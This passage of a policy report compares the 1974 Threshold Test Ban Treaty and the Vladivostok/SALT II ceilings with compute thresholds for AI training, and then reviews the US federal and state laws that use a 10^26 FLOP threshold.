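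Participants remember the choice of number differently. General Ernest Graves, who worked on the American weapons programme, recalled a first proposal of 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories concluded that this would make it hard to improve their designs, and Graves credited their efforts with tripling the figure. Ten years later, Bill Hyland, a former deputy of Kissinger's, told Timerbaev that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons. According to Hyland, Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then had Nixon propose 150.

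In June 1974, Kissinger told American agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* that the limit had to be at least 100 kilotons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit shows that the Americans proposed 150 kilotons and that Brezhnev accepted it as "a big concession on our part". Neither document bases the 150-kiloton figure on a level of danger or on what instruments could measure.

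The Soviet weapons ministry had wanted a more complicated rule, with a quota of one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet diplomats dropped the idea because it would have required strict monitoring and because they could hardly defend a megaton limit in public. The two delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks, leaving a single limit blank for the leaders to fill in.

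The American government did not offer a full ban because it wanted to keep testing. At the summit, Brezhnev complained that the two countries would seem to be continuing the arms race, and he asked for a complete ban within four or five years. Kissinger refused to set any date, and Nixon argued that a date might delay a ban until then. The two sides settled for a promise to keep negotiating.

The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to keep their number of tests to a minimum, but did not set a number. The United States then averaged 17 a year, according to a paper in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. According to a later State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger and Gromyko agreed to omit the words "including consideration of reducing the levels" from the treaty's review article. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons for as long as the United States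 tested.

### The rush before March 1976

Even before signing the treaty, American officials began planning how to use the time left until the limit took effect. In his June memorandum, Kissinger ordered a programme to "complete all essential testing above a 100 KT threshold" by the start of 1976. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for the limit to start no earlier than July 1976, and for five tests a year above it for some time after that.

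They got most of the time they wanted, but not the quota. Graves recalled insisting on 18 months to finish work that needed large explosions, and winning extra money for it. In Moscow, Gromyko first suggested 1 January 1976 for the limit to take effect, and Kissinger held out for 15 April. They compromised on 31 March, almost 21 months after the signing.

The Department of Energy notes a series of high-yield tests in March 1976, the last month before the limit. It had been reporting every test between 200 and 1,000 kilotons in one category, and that month it split the category in two. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, plot the yields of American tests from 1963 to 1984, with a burst of large explosions just before the limit and none above 150 kilotons after it. Graves said the laboratories had difficulty completing the programme but considered it a success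 overall.

Most American yields were secret, so Evernden and Marsh worked them out from the depth of each explosion, which the government did publish. Engineers bury larger bombs deeper, usually by the rule

depth in feet = 450 × cube root of the yield in kilotons

so a bomb of 150 kilotons goes down about 2,400 feet. The method is too rough to settle the yield of one test, but it gives a good picture of the whole programme.

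Soviet designers may have had less need to hurry. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought in March 1974 that the Soviets had probably already tested the warheads for their new missiles. The Soviet Union deployed several of these missiles between 1973 and 1976, with warheads that the CIA estimated at 300 to 600 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh find five explosions of about that size at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site of the largest Soviet tests. The very large tests there stopped in 1976.

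### What designers could still do

In a modern two-stage warhead, a small nuclear explosive called the primary produces X-rays that compress and ignite a second stage, which releases most of the energy. Evernden and Marsh infer from the test records that both countries used primaries of no more than 10 to 30 kilotons. Designers could therefore stay under the 150-kiloton limit by testing every primary at full strength with a weakened second stage. They could then calculate how the complete weapon would perform. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1986 that this gave reasonable assurance that a design would work at full yield.

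The limit therefore had little effect on new weapons. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concludes that the test treaties did not prevent either country from developing new types of warheads and bombs. Harold Agnew, a former weapons-laboratory director, thought that tests below 5 or 10 kilotons could do little to improve a country's strategic position. If he was right, the limit would have had to be at least 15 times lower to prevent such improvement.

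The limit still changed what the two countries tested. From 1965 to 1974, the United States spread its tests almost evenly across yields from 20 to 1,000 kilotons, but after March 1976 it stopped testing in the upper part of that range. In the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the White House claimed that under the treaty neither country could any longer test weapons "going beyond the fractional-megaton range".

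The limit may have hindered Soviet designers more than American ones. Evernden and Marsh find that Soviet tests from 1976 to 1980 resembled American tests from 1965 to 1969, but without the large explosions. If Soviet designers were following the American path some years behind, the limit prevented full-scale tests that the Americans had found useful at the same stage. A limit that takes effect after the leader has finished its large tests can mainly constrain the follower.

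### Measuring a bomb from another continent

The treaty allowed each country to monitor the other only with its own instruments, from outside the other's territory. The US government was confident that it could tell an explosion of about 150 kilotons from an earthquake, but it also had to judge whether the explosion was above or below the limit.

Seismologists do this in two steps. They first measure the height of a seismic wave and correct it for distance, which gives a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. For P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth, Evernden and Marsh give this formula for large explosions in hard rock in Nevada:

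log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

An explosion of magnitude 6.2 in Nevada therefore has a yield of about 630 kilotons. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, old, solid rock that transmits them well. The same bomb produces a larger magnitude there, so analysts have to subtract the difference, called the bias, before using the formula. Subtracting another 0.1 lowers the estimated yield by about a quarter.

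| Assumed bias | Estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test at Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's correction from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's best estimate | 173 kilotons |

Seismologists could check the bias without visiting the Soviet Union. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and are largely unaffected by the deep rock. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave yield estimates were three to four times higher than the Rayleigh-wave estimates, and a correction of 0.45 made the two agree for Semipalatinsk. Seismologists independently got the same figure from P-wave travel times.

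The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had proposed a limit of magnitude 5.8 instead of a limit in kilotons. Because of this difference in geology, 5.8 corresponds to about 200 kilotons in Nevada and 55 at Semipalatinsk by Evernden and Marsh's figures, so the limit would have allowed the Americans almost four times the yield it allowed the Soviets. A common limit on AI models' perplexity per token could be unequal in a similar way, because companies split words into tokens differently.

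### The accusations

The largest Soviet tests rose from magnitude 5.8 just after March 1976 to 6.2 in the following years. Correcting for a bias of 0.45 gives yields of about 55 and 173 kilotons, which suggests that the Soviet Union started well below the limit and then moved up to it. With the official correction of 0.2, the largest tests appeared to be more than twice the limit.

Scientists in the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government refused to accept their results until 1977 and then chose a correction that was too small, for reasons it never specified. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) lists Soviet violations among the treaty's flaws. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the Soviet Union's obligations.

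The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since the signing, about ten had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. Random error alone would produce some of these high estimates, because even with the right correction for bias, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear larger.

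The usual yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. At that uncertainty, about one in five tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed 200 kilotons. If analysts reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, about one in 60 would.

Cheating was still risky despite these errors. A government planning a 300-kiloton test could not know whether the estimate would be too high or too low, and it would come out at 150 kilotons or less only about once in 40 times. Each further test would add to the risk of exposure. Studies of the whole series of Soviet tests found a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. But Evernden and Marsh calculate about 175 kilotons for the five largest, and leave open whether these tests slightly exceeded the limit or the correction was still too small. They see no technical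 advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

A designer cannot predict exactly how powerful a new bomb will be, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. In 1976 Scowcroft set out the American position in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*. Laboratories would design tests for yields right up to 150 kilotons, and the American ambassador was not to commit himself on how large a slight breach could be.

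The two countries consulted quietly. By the spring of 1985, the United States had sent 13 inquiries about possible excesses and the Soviet Union had sent eight. Timerbaev writes that none led to any particular claims, and he attributes many of them to differences in geology. The understanding could not resolve the public dispute, because it covered accidental excesses and the accusation was of systematic cheating.

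### From signature to ratification

The first obstacle to ratification was an exception for peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union used nuclear devices for engineering work such as storing gas underground, 124 times in all, and nobody could reliably tell such an explosion from a weapons test. According to the State Department record, Kissinger told Gromyko that the Senate would not ratify the treaty until the two countries closed this loophole. In 1976, a second treaty, which took 18 months to negotiate, applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It also let foreign observers attend the largest group explosions, which was new.

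The Senate still did not consent to ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The treaty's protocol required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have improved the measurements. But the exchange was due only on ratification, so the Senate could not get this evidence without first consenting. Many experts doubted that the data would have been enough, because neither country could have checked the other's figures.

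The Reagan administration proposed measuring yields with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The engineers work out the speed of the shock wave from how fast the cable shortens, then use that speed and the properties of the rock to calculate the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could do about as well once both countries had calibrated their test sites, without foreigners having to attend every test.

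In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try the methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each let the other's scientists bring equipment to its test site and measure one explosion. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library 1988) and the second near Semipalatinsk in September. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet work, later told a newspaper that the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kilotons, although both sides had agreed not to exceed 150. Timerbaev repeats this and adds that the Americans asked the Soviet side not to mention it publicly.

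The governments signed new protocols on 1 June 1990. These allowed monitoring teams to visit the other country's test site, take rock samples, inspect the container holding the bomb and measure the shock wave from close by. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they also provided for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed. The last test listed in the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000) took place in September 1992, so the new rules applied to less than two years of American testing.

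### A substitute for a full ban, or a step towards one

Supporters of a full ban were disappointed from the start. FAS (1974) rejected the treaty and urged both governments to reopen negotiations. Its members had expected a limit of 15 kilotons at worst, and they thought any threshold would be harder to monitor than a complete ban. The later dispute over yields supports this view for large tests, since a full ban would have required seismologists only to detect an explosion, but a full ban is harder to verify when explosions are very small or muffled.

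Some evidence also suggests that officials used the treaty as a substitute for a full ban. According to a 1977 Department of Defense document, the Joint Chiefs, who had opposed a threshold in 1974, now wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty as soon as possible. They wanted testing to continue during talks on a full ban. In the 1980s the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own for 18 months, but the Reagan administration rejected a full ban for the foreseeable future. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) argued for a much lower limit instead. None of this shows that a full ban would have succeeded without the treaty, since the American military opposed one before, during and after the negotiations.

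Defenders of the threshold treaty point to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments concluded in 1996 and which bans all nuclear explosions. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* credits the earlier treaty with mechanisms and methods that were important in creating the full ban. Timerbaev likewise writes that negotiators reused some elements of the 1974 and 1976 treaties. However, the US Senate rejected the full ban in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and it had not entered into force when Timerbaev wrote.

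The timing suggests that the 1974 treaty did not produce this progress by itself. Both countries kept to the limit for about ten years, yet verification of weapons tests hardly improved and suspicion grew. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Soviet and American weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 and measured each other's explosions in 1988, and the two countries had new protocols in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as a product of the thaw between the two countries. Scientists from San Diego were also working near Semipalatinsk by then, on a project that a private environmental group had funded.

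The treaty gave the two governments something to cooperate on when relations improved. They designed the experiment to settle a dispute that would not have existed without the 150-kiloton limit. Observers at peaceful explosions also date from 1976, before the improvement in relations. But a full ban depends on finding small, hidden explosions, and CORRTEX cannot do that because its users have to know where the bomb is. The treaty probably contributed more to the habit of admitting foreign scientists than to solving the main technical problem of a full ban.

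### What carries over to a compute ceiling

This case supports the supporters' first claim. The same leaders who could not agree to stop testing agreed on a limit that left room for it, and their delegations negotiated the text in only about three weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union then kept to the limit for 14 years without ratifying the treaty. But they had chosen a limit that required little change from them, and Downs and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that kind of compliance.

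The rush before March 1976 is a more practical warning. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow almost 17-fold in 21 months. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP, they would reach 1.5 × 10^28, so a ceiling of 10^28 with the same delay could be exceeded before it took effect. Developers would also keep what they gained, as the weapons laboratories did, because they could go on using and copying their models after the deadline. Aguirre's counting rule would limit the benefit for later models. Applying the ceiling from the day of signature would be simpler, and would burden developers little if no run is near it.

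Negotiators could also avoid the trap over ratification by having the two sides start exchanging data at signature. In the nuclear case, both sides argued for years about a correction that a few joint measurements could have settled. Re-running one training run from each side as an early trial could prevent similar disputes over FLOP. It would also be useful to allow slight breaches up to a written percentage. The percentage could be small, because a developer knows a run's total in advance, whereas a bomb designer learns the yield only from the explosion.

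The treaty differs from a compute ceiling in other ways. Foreign seismometers could record every large nuclear test, but a training run produces no comparable signal. The treaty also restricted only tests, so a government could still build and deploy a 500-kiloton warhead if it trusted its calculations. A developer cannot have a 2 × 10^28 FLOP model without training it. A compute ceiling would therefore prohibit the product itself, which would give developers more reason to resist it.

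Most importantly, warhead designers had finished their largest weapons by the mid-1970s and needed fewer big explosions, so the limit became easier to accept over time. AI developers are moving to larger training runs, so a compute ceiling would increasingly constrain them. The United States and the Soviet Union quietly observed the 150-kiloton limit for years, but that is weak evidence that AI developers would accept a limit of 10^28 FLOP once they had the chips and customers to exceed it.

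## Case history: the Vladivostok accord and SALT II

Less than five months after the test-ban summit, Brezhnev met a new American president, Gerald Ford, near Vladivostok. On 24 November 1974 they agreed that neither country would have more than 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for delivering nuclear weapons. The United States then had about 2,300 and the Soviet Union about 2,500, so this was a high ceiling for the Americans. Critics said the limit licensed a build-up, because each government would treat the number as a target.

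The accord came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first round, SALT I, produced an Interim Agreement in 1972. That agreement held the United States to 1,710 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union to about 2,350, but left out bombers and did not limit warheads (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, *SALT Fact Sheet*, 1974). The second round turned the Vladivostok numbers into a treaty, SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979.

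### The limits and the forces under them

Both agreements limited delivery vehicles, meaning launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, launchers on submarines, and heavy bombers. They also set a separate, smaller limit on missiles with MIRVs, which are multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* gives the text the two governments agreed on in December 1974. The text allowed each country up to 2,400 delivery vehicles until the end of 1985, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Each country could choose its own mix and modernise its weapons, but neither could build new launchers for land-based missiles. The text did not limit the number of warheads on a missile.

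SALT II kept both limits and added stricter ones. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) lowered the total to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 and gave each country until the end of that year to finish dismantling the excess. (The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mistakenly dates the lower limit to 1985.) The limit of 1,320 now also covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within it, each country could have up to 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, of which at most 820 could be land-based.

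| | Limit | US, late 1974 | USSR, late 1974 | US, June 1979 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,300 | 2,500 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | – | None yet | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | – | None yet | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed land-based missiles | 820 | – | None yet | 550 | 608 |

The 1979 figures are those each government declared when it signed, and the 1974 totals come from the White House. In *SALT Two*, an assessment written soon after the Vladivostok meeting, Sloss (1978) counts 2,147 American and 2,548 Soviet delivery vehicles. His American total differs from the White House's because he included fewer bombers.

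### More warheads on the same number of missiles

Negotiators limited launchers, such as missile silos, because satellites could count them. Spare missiles were easy to hide, and satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT II dealt with the warhead problem through a counting rule that Sloss had described as the simplest approach. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as having them. The rule overstated the number of MIRVs but was easy to check.

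SALT II also limited the warheads on each missile to the largest number already tested, which was ten for land-based missiles and 14 for submarine ones. But each country could still add many warheads by replacing single-warhead missiles with MIRVed ones. The next table shows the most warheads that each country's missiles could have carried.

| | US missiles | US missile warheads | Soviet missiles | Soviet missile warheads |
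|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MIRVs (US 1967, USSR 1974) | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,358 |
| June 1979 | 1,710 | Up to 9,300 | 2,348 | Up to 7,500 |
| SALT II limits, end of 1985 | 1,710 | Up to 11,300 | 2,094 | Up to 9,700 |

In the first row, warheads that fall on the same target count as one. The other rows multiply the number of missiles by the most warheads the treaty allowed for existing types. They assume the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, its largest missile, and that neither country changed its number of bombers except to meet the limit of 2,250.

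Actual loads were lower, but bombers carried thousands more weapons. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the United States had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads in all and the Soviet Union had more than 5,000. By the mid-1980s each had about 10,000. The number of American missiles did not change between 1967 and 1979, and the Soviet number was almost the same in 1979 as in 1974. So the limits on launchers held while the number of warheads multiplied.

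Neither agreement limited accuracy, which matters more than explosive power for destroying a silo. Analysts commonly use the rule

power to destroy a silo ∝ yield^(2/3) / (typical miss distance)^2

so halving the miss distance has the same effect as making the bomb eight times as powerful. In the early 1980s the Pentagon estimated that one warhead from a ten-warhead SS-18 had a better than even chance of destroying an American Minuteman silo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*. Two such warheads would have had at least a 75 per cent chance if their failures were independent. The Soviet Union could have aimed two at each of the 1,054 American land-based launchers with 211 missiles, less than a tenth of the delivery vehicles that SALT II allowed it.

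The treaty did restrict new designs. Each country could test only one new type of land-based missile, and a change of more than 5 per cent in a missile's length, diameter or weight generally made it a new type. But other improvements continued. In April 1986 the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* predicted that new and improved systems would replace nearly all Soviet intercontinental forces within about ten years. Most of these systems were already in production or flight testing.

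### The charge that ceilings become targets

Senator Henry Jackson led the opposition to the Vladivostok accord. He thought its limit of 2,400 was too high and wanted Congress to send the agreement back for renegotiation, as NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reported. He had also criticised SALT I, which he expected to speed up a technological arms race, according to the Office of the Historian.

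Some critics said the ceilings only ratified existing plans. Aviation Week (1974) wrote that the accord let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated". Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, pointed out that the limits would not constrain either country until it had built up to them. Others, Sloss reports, went further and argued that the accord would cause a build-up, because the United States would have to add weapons to reach equality with the Soviet Union. The two criticisms partly conflict, because a ceiling that only ratifies existing plans does not enlarge them.

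Declassified minutes from the National Security Council (1974) give the second criticism some support. On 2 December Ford told his advisers that, having set a cap, they had to "fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger said that if Congress refused, it would be accepting perceived inferiority. He also worried that the Soviet Union might abandon the agreement if it believed the United States had no chance of reaching its levels. When Kissinger remarked that both countries had more weapons than they needed at any level, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked him not to say so in public, because it would not help get the defence budget passed.

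That evening Ford told reporters that the United States had an "obligation to stay up to that ceiling", according to the transcript in Department of State (1974). One reporter asked how the accord could be a cap when it did not limit warheads or the weight a missile could carry. Ford said the United States could build heavier missiles and put more warheads on them, and he called this flexibility "one of the benefits of this agreement". NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. view of Vladivostok* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General George Brown, also favoured building up within the limits.

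So American officials used the ceiling as a target when they argued for money. But by June 1979 the United States had 2,283 delivery vehicles, slightly fewer than in 1974 and 117 below the ceiling, although Sloss had thought it might build up to 2,400. It put MIRVs on more missiles, but it had begun doing so before either agreement.

Soviet submarines are a better example for the critics. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 950 submarine launchers if it retired older missiles. The Soviet Union had 740 launchers when Sloss wrote and exactly 950 in 1979. The limit may have become a target, or it may have stopped the Soviet Union from building more. The figures fit both explanations, though Sloss doubted that the Soviet Union had any military reason to want many more than 950.

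### The case for the accord

Kissinger's main defence was that the United States could not have negotiated a lower limit. He told the council that the Soviet Union had wanted at least 1,000 MIRVed missiles within five years, and that only a large American programme could have persuaded it to accept a limit below 1,320. When Jackson called for renegotiation, Kissinger replied that Congress would first have to approve up to $10 billion for new weapons to give the Soviet Union a reason to agree.

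He also said there was no difference between a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and one of 2,200. Sloss agreed, and thought even limits 25 per cent lower would make little strategic difference. If they were right, Jackson should have argued for a limit on warheads instead, which would have constrained both countries much more than 200 fewer launchers.

Supporters also said the ceilings would reduce worst-case planning. Planners who do not know how many missiles a rival will build tend to prepare for the largest plausible number, and the rival then does the same. A ceiling that both countries can check rules out the highest estimates. Sloss accepted this for the number of missiles, but he thought the worst cases most people feared involved accuracy, submarine hunting and more warheads per missile, which the Vladivostok accord did not limit.

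The promised Soviet reductions were small and slow to arrive. The White House said in 1974 that the Soviet Union would have to give up about 100 delivery vehicles. In 1979 it still had 2,504, and would have had to remove 254 to reach the lower SALT II limit. The treaty required these cuts only after it entered into force, and it never did.

The last argument was that governments could not negotiate cuts while both forces were growing, because they had no agreed starting point. Doty was disappointed by the high numbers but thought the accord had removed several obstacles to serious limits. The Soviet Union had dropped its demands to count American aircraft based in Europe and to receive compensation for British and French submarines. An internal Ford administration paper in the Ford Library describes equality at "very high levels" as a valuable precedent for later talks.

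### What might have happened without the limits

Ford judged the accord against forecasts of future Soviet forces, telling the council that the lowest, middle and highest intelligence estimates were all above 2,400. The CIA's director, William Colby, said the same was true of MIRVed missiles, but warned that many of the projections were judgements that critics could attack.

A year later the CIA compared the forces it expected under the Vladivostok limits with those the Soviet Union might build without them. According to minutes in the Ford Library, Kissinger said the limits would mean about 400 fewer Soviet missiles with MIRVs, or some 2,000 to 3,000 fewer warheads. If the forecast was right, the ceiling prevented a substantial build-up, though it still allowed another.

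American plans are easier to check. The White House fact sheet says there was "essentially no constraint" on planned American delivery vehicles. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's memo says the Pentagon planned 1,450 MIRVed missiles by fiscal year 1983, so the limit of 1,320 was 9 per cent below the plan. Sloss was nearly right in thinking that the negotiators chose 1,320 to fit American programmes.

But plans and forecasts often exceed what governments build. The American plan included 154 MX missiles and 600 Minuteman IIIs. In June 1979 the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs and no MX missiles in service, and its total of 1,046 MIRVed missiles was well below both the plan and the ceiling. Budget disputes and delays might have kept the total below 1,450 in 1983 even without an agreement.

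The Soviet Union went from no MIRVed missiles to 752 in about four and a half years, or roughly 165 a year. At that rate it would have reached the SALT II limit of 1,200 in early 1982. In the months before it signed the treaty, it was adding only about 77 a year, and at that rate it would have reached the limit in 1985. The limit on MIRVs would therefore have started to restrict the Soviet Union seven to eleven years after Vladivostok.

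The case that the limits on total launchers prevented a build-up is weaker. Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, so American planners had reason to fear further growth. But by late 1974, both countries seemed more interested in improving their missiles than in adding to them. Sloss writes that the United States had decided in the late 1960s to add warheads rather than launchers, and that new Soviet missiles were clearly replacing old ones.

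On this evidence, the Vladivostok ceilings mostly formalized existing plans and gave each government some protection against a much larger build-up. Only Soviet planning records could show whether the Soviet Union intended to go further, because American records show only what American officials expected it to do.

### Observance until 1986 and the START cuts

Neither country ratified SALT II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both honoured its terms until 1986, one year after the treaty was due to expire. The United States kept to the limit of 1,320 while its forces were still below it. In November 1986, soon after reaching the limit, it exceeded it by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

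The years of negotiation did improve verification. The Vladivostok text contained no rules for checking compliance, but by 1979 the two governments had agreed on how to count MIRVed missiles and how to tell different kinds of bomber apart. They also exchanged figures for their forces and promised to update them twice a year. Each country would check compliance with its own satellites and other equipment, without sending inspectors to the other's territory. The case shows that negotiators who keep talking can use the time under a high ceiling to work out practical rules.

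SALT II also committed both countries to seek a replacement well before 1985, but they did not sign one, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), until 1991. The Department of State's *START Treaty* limits each country to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, with at most 4,900 of those warheads on missiles. It also allows only 154 heavy land-based missiles, half the number of SS-18s the Soviet Union had deployed.

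START set equal totals for the same three kinds of delivery vehicle as the Vladivostok accord, so the earlier work probably helped. But between SALT II and START, Gorbachev came to power and relations improved, as also happened between the test-ban treaty's signing and its ratification. High ceilings alone produced no large cuts in the first ten years.

The delay also mattered because warheads multiplied in the meantime. START limited missile warheads directly and required a deep cut, but its ceiling of 4,900 was still about twice the number the Soviet Union had when Ford and Brezhnev met in 1974.

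### What carries over to a compute ceiling

A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP could become a target in a similar way. Once governments had agreed on a number, officials in a country whose largest run was 2 × 10^27 could describe the difference as a gap and ask for money to close it. The American government made this kind of argument in 1974, when its forces were only 100 below the limit. The effect would probably be greatest in a country that was behind and had a national AI project. Leading companies already want larger models because customers pay for better ones, so a ceiling would give them little extra reason to build them.

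The SALT record also suggests that such talk does not always lead to building. A larger danger is that a ceiling does not limit improvements in quality. In the arms race, these were MIRVs and more accurate missiles, and the nearest AI counterpart is algorithmic efficiency. A training ceiling also does not stop developers from running more copies of each model.

Negotiators eventually limited warheads, but they would find it harder to limit algorithms. Inspectors can count warheads once a government lets them near the missile, whereas a better training method may be a few lines of code that many people know. The closest equivalent to the SALT II counting rule would be to classify models by the abilities they have shown in tests and apply stricter rules to every model in the more capable classes. That would cover gains in quality, although developers would have to train a model before anyone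 could classify it.

By 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other many times over, so extra launchers added little and both governments could accept a limit on them. No one has found a comparable point at which making an AI model larger stops being useful. AI developers may therefore push much harder against a limit on training compute than the superpowers did against the limit of 2,400 launchers.

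## The record of domestic 10^26 FLOP thresholds

Domestic reporting thresholds are a closer precedent for a FLOP limit than arms treaties are. In October 2023, the US government set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, almost five times the compute of the largest training run then known. A developer exceeded it in February 2025, and three American states have since written the same number into law.

### A placeholder that outlived its order

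President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gives no reason for choosing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the Secretary had written that definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower.

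Companies had to report planned training as well as finished models, so officials could learn of a large run before it was over. The order also required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed and 40 per cent utilisation, a developer needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

President Trump revoked the order, along with many others, when he took office in January 2025, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and the first model known to have crossed its threshold, xAI's Grok-3, was released a month after the revocation. A ceiling with several years of headroom could also be abandoned before any model reaches it, though leaving a treaty is usually harder for a government than revoking an order.

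By then other officials had copied the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning such a model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as creating a new model, with separate duties for the developer. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. It placed requirements on "controlled models" above 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

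All three rules would have let officials change the number without new legislation, but it was still 10^26 when each rule ended. Biden's order gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Diffusion Framework gave it to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. California's *SB 1047* required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year from January 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

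The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and has applied the duties for the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. Its AI Office can raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The threshold covered models that people were already using, including GPT-4, so it never had headroom above the largest existing models.

### Three states adopt a number already passed

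California's governor signed a second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, seven months after Grok-3 had crossed 10^26 FLOP. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The legislature wanted to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

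Any developer with a model above the threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

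New York's RAISE Act at first applied only to models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The cost test would have worked as a slowly rising compute threshold. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so $100 million bought roughly 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If computing speed per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, the amount of compute that $100 million buys doubles about every 2.3 years.

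In 2026 New York's legislators replaced that version with California's definitions, keeping the fixed 10^26 threshold and dropping one that would have risen automatically. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the heavier duties now depend on the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. The legislators also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

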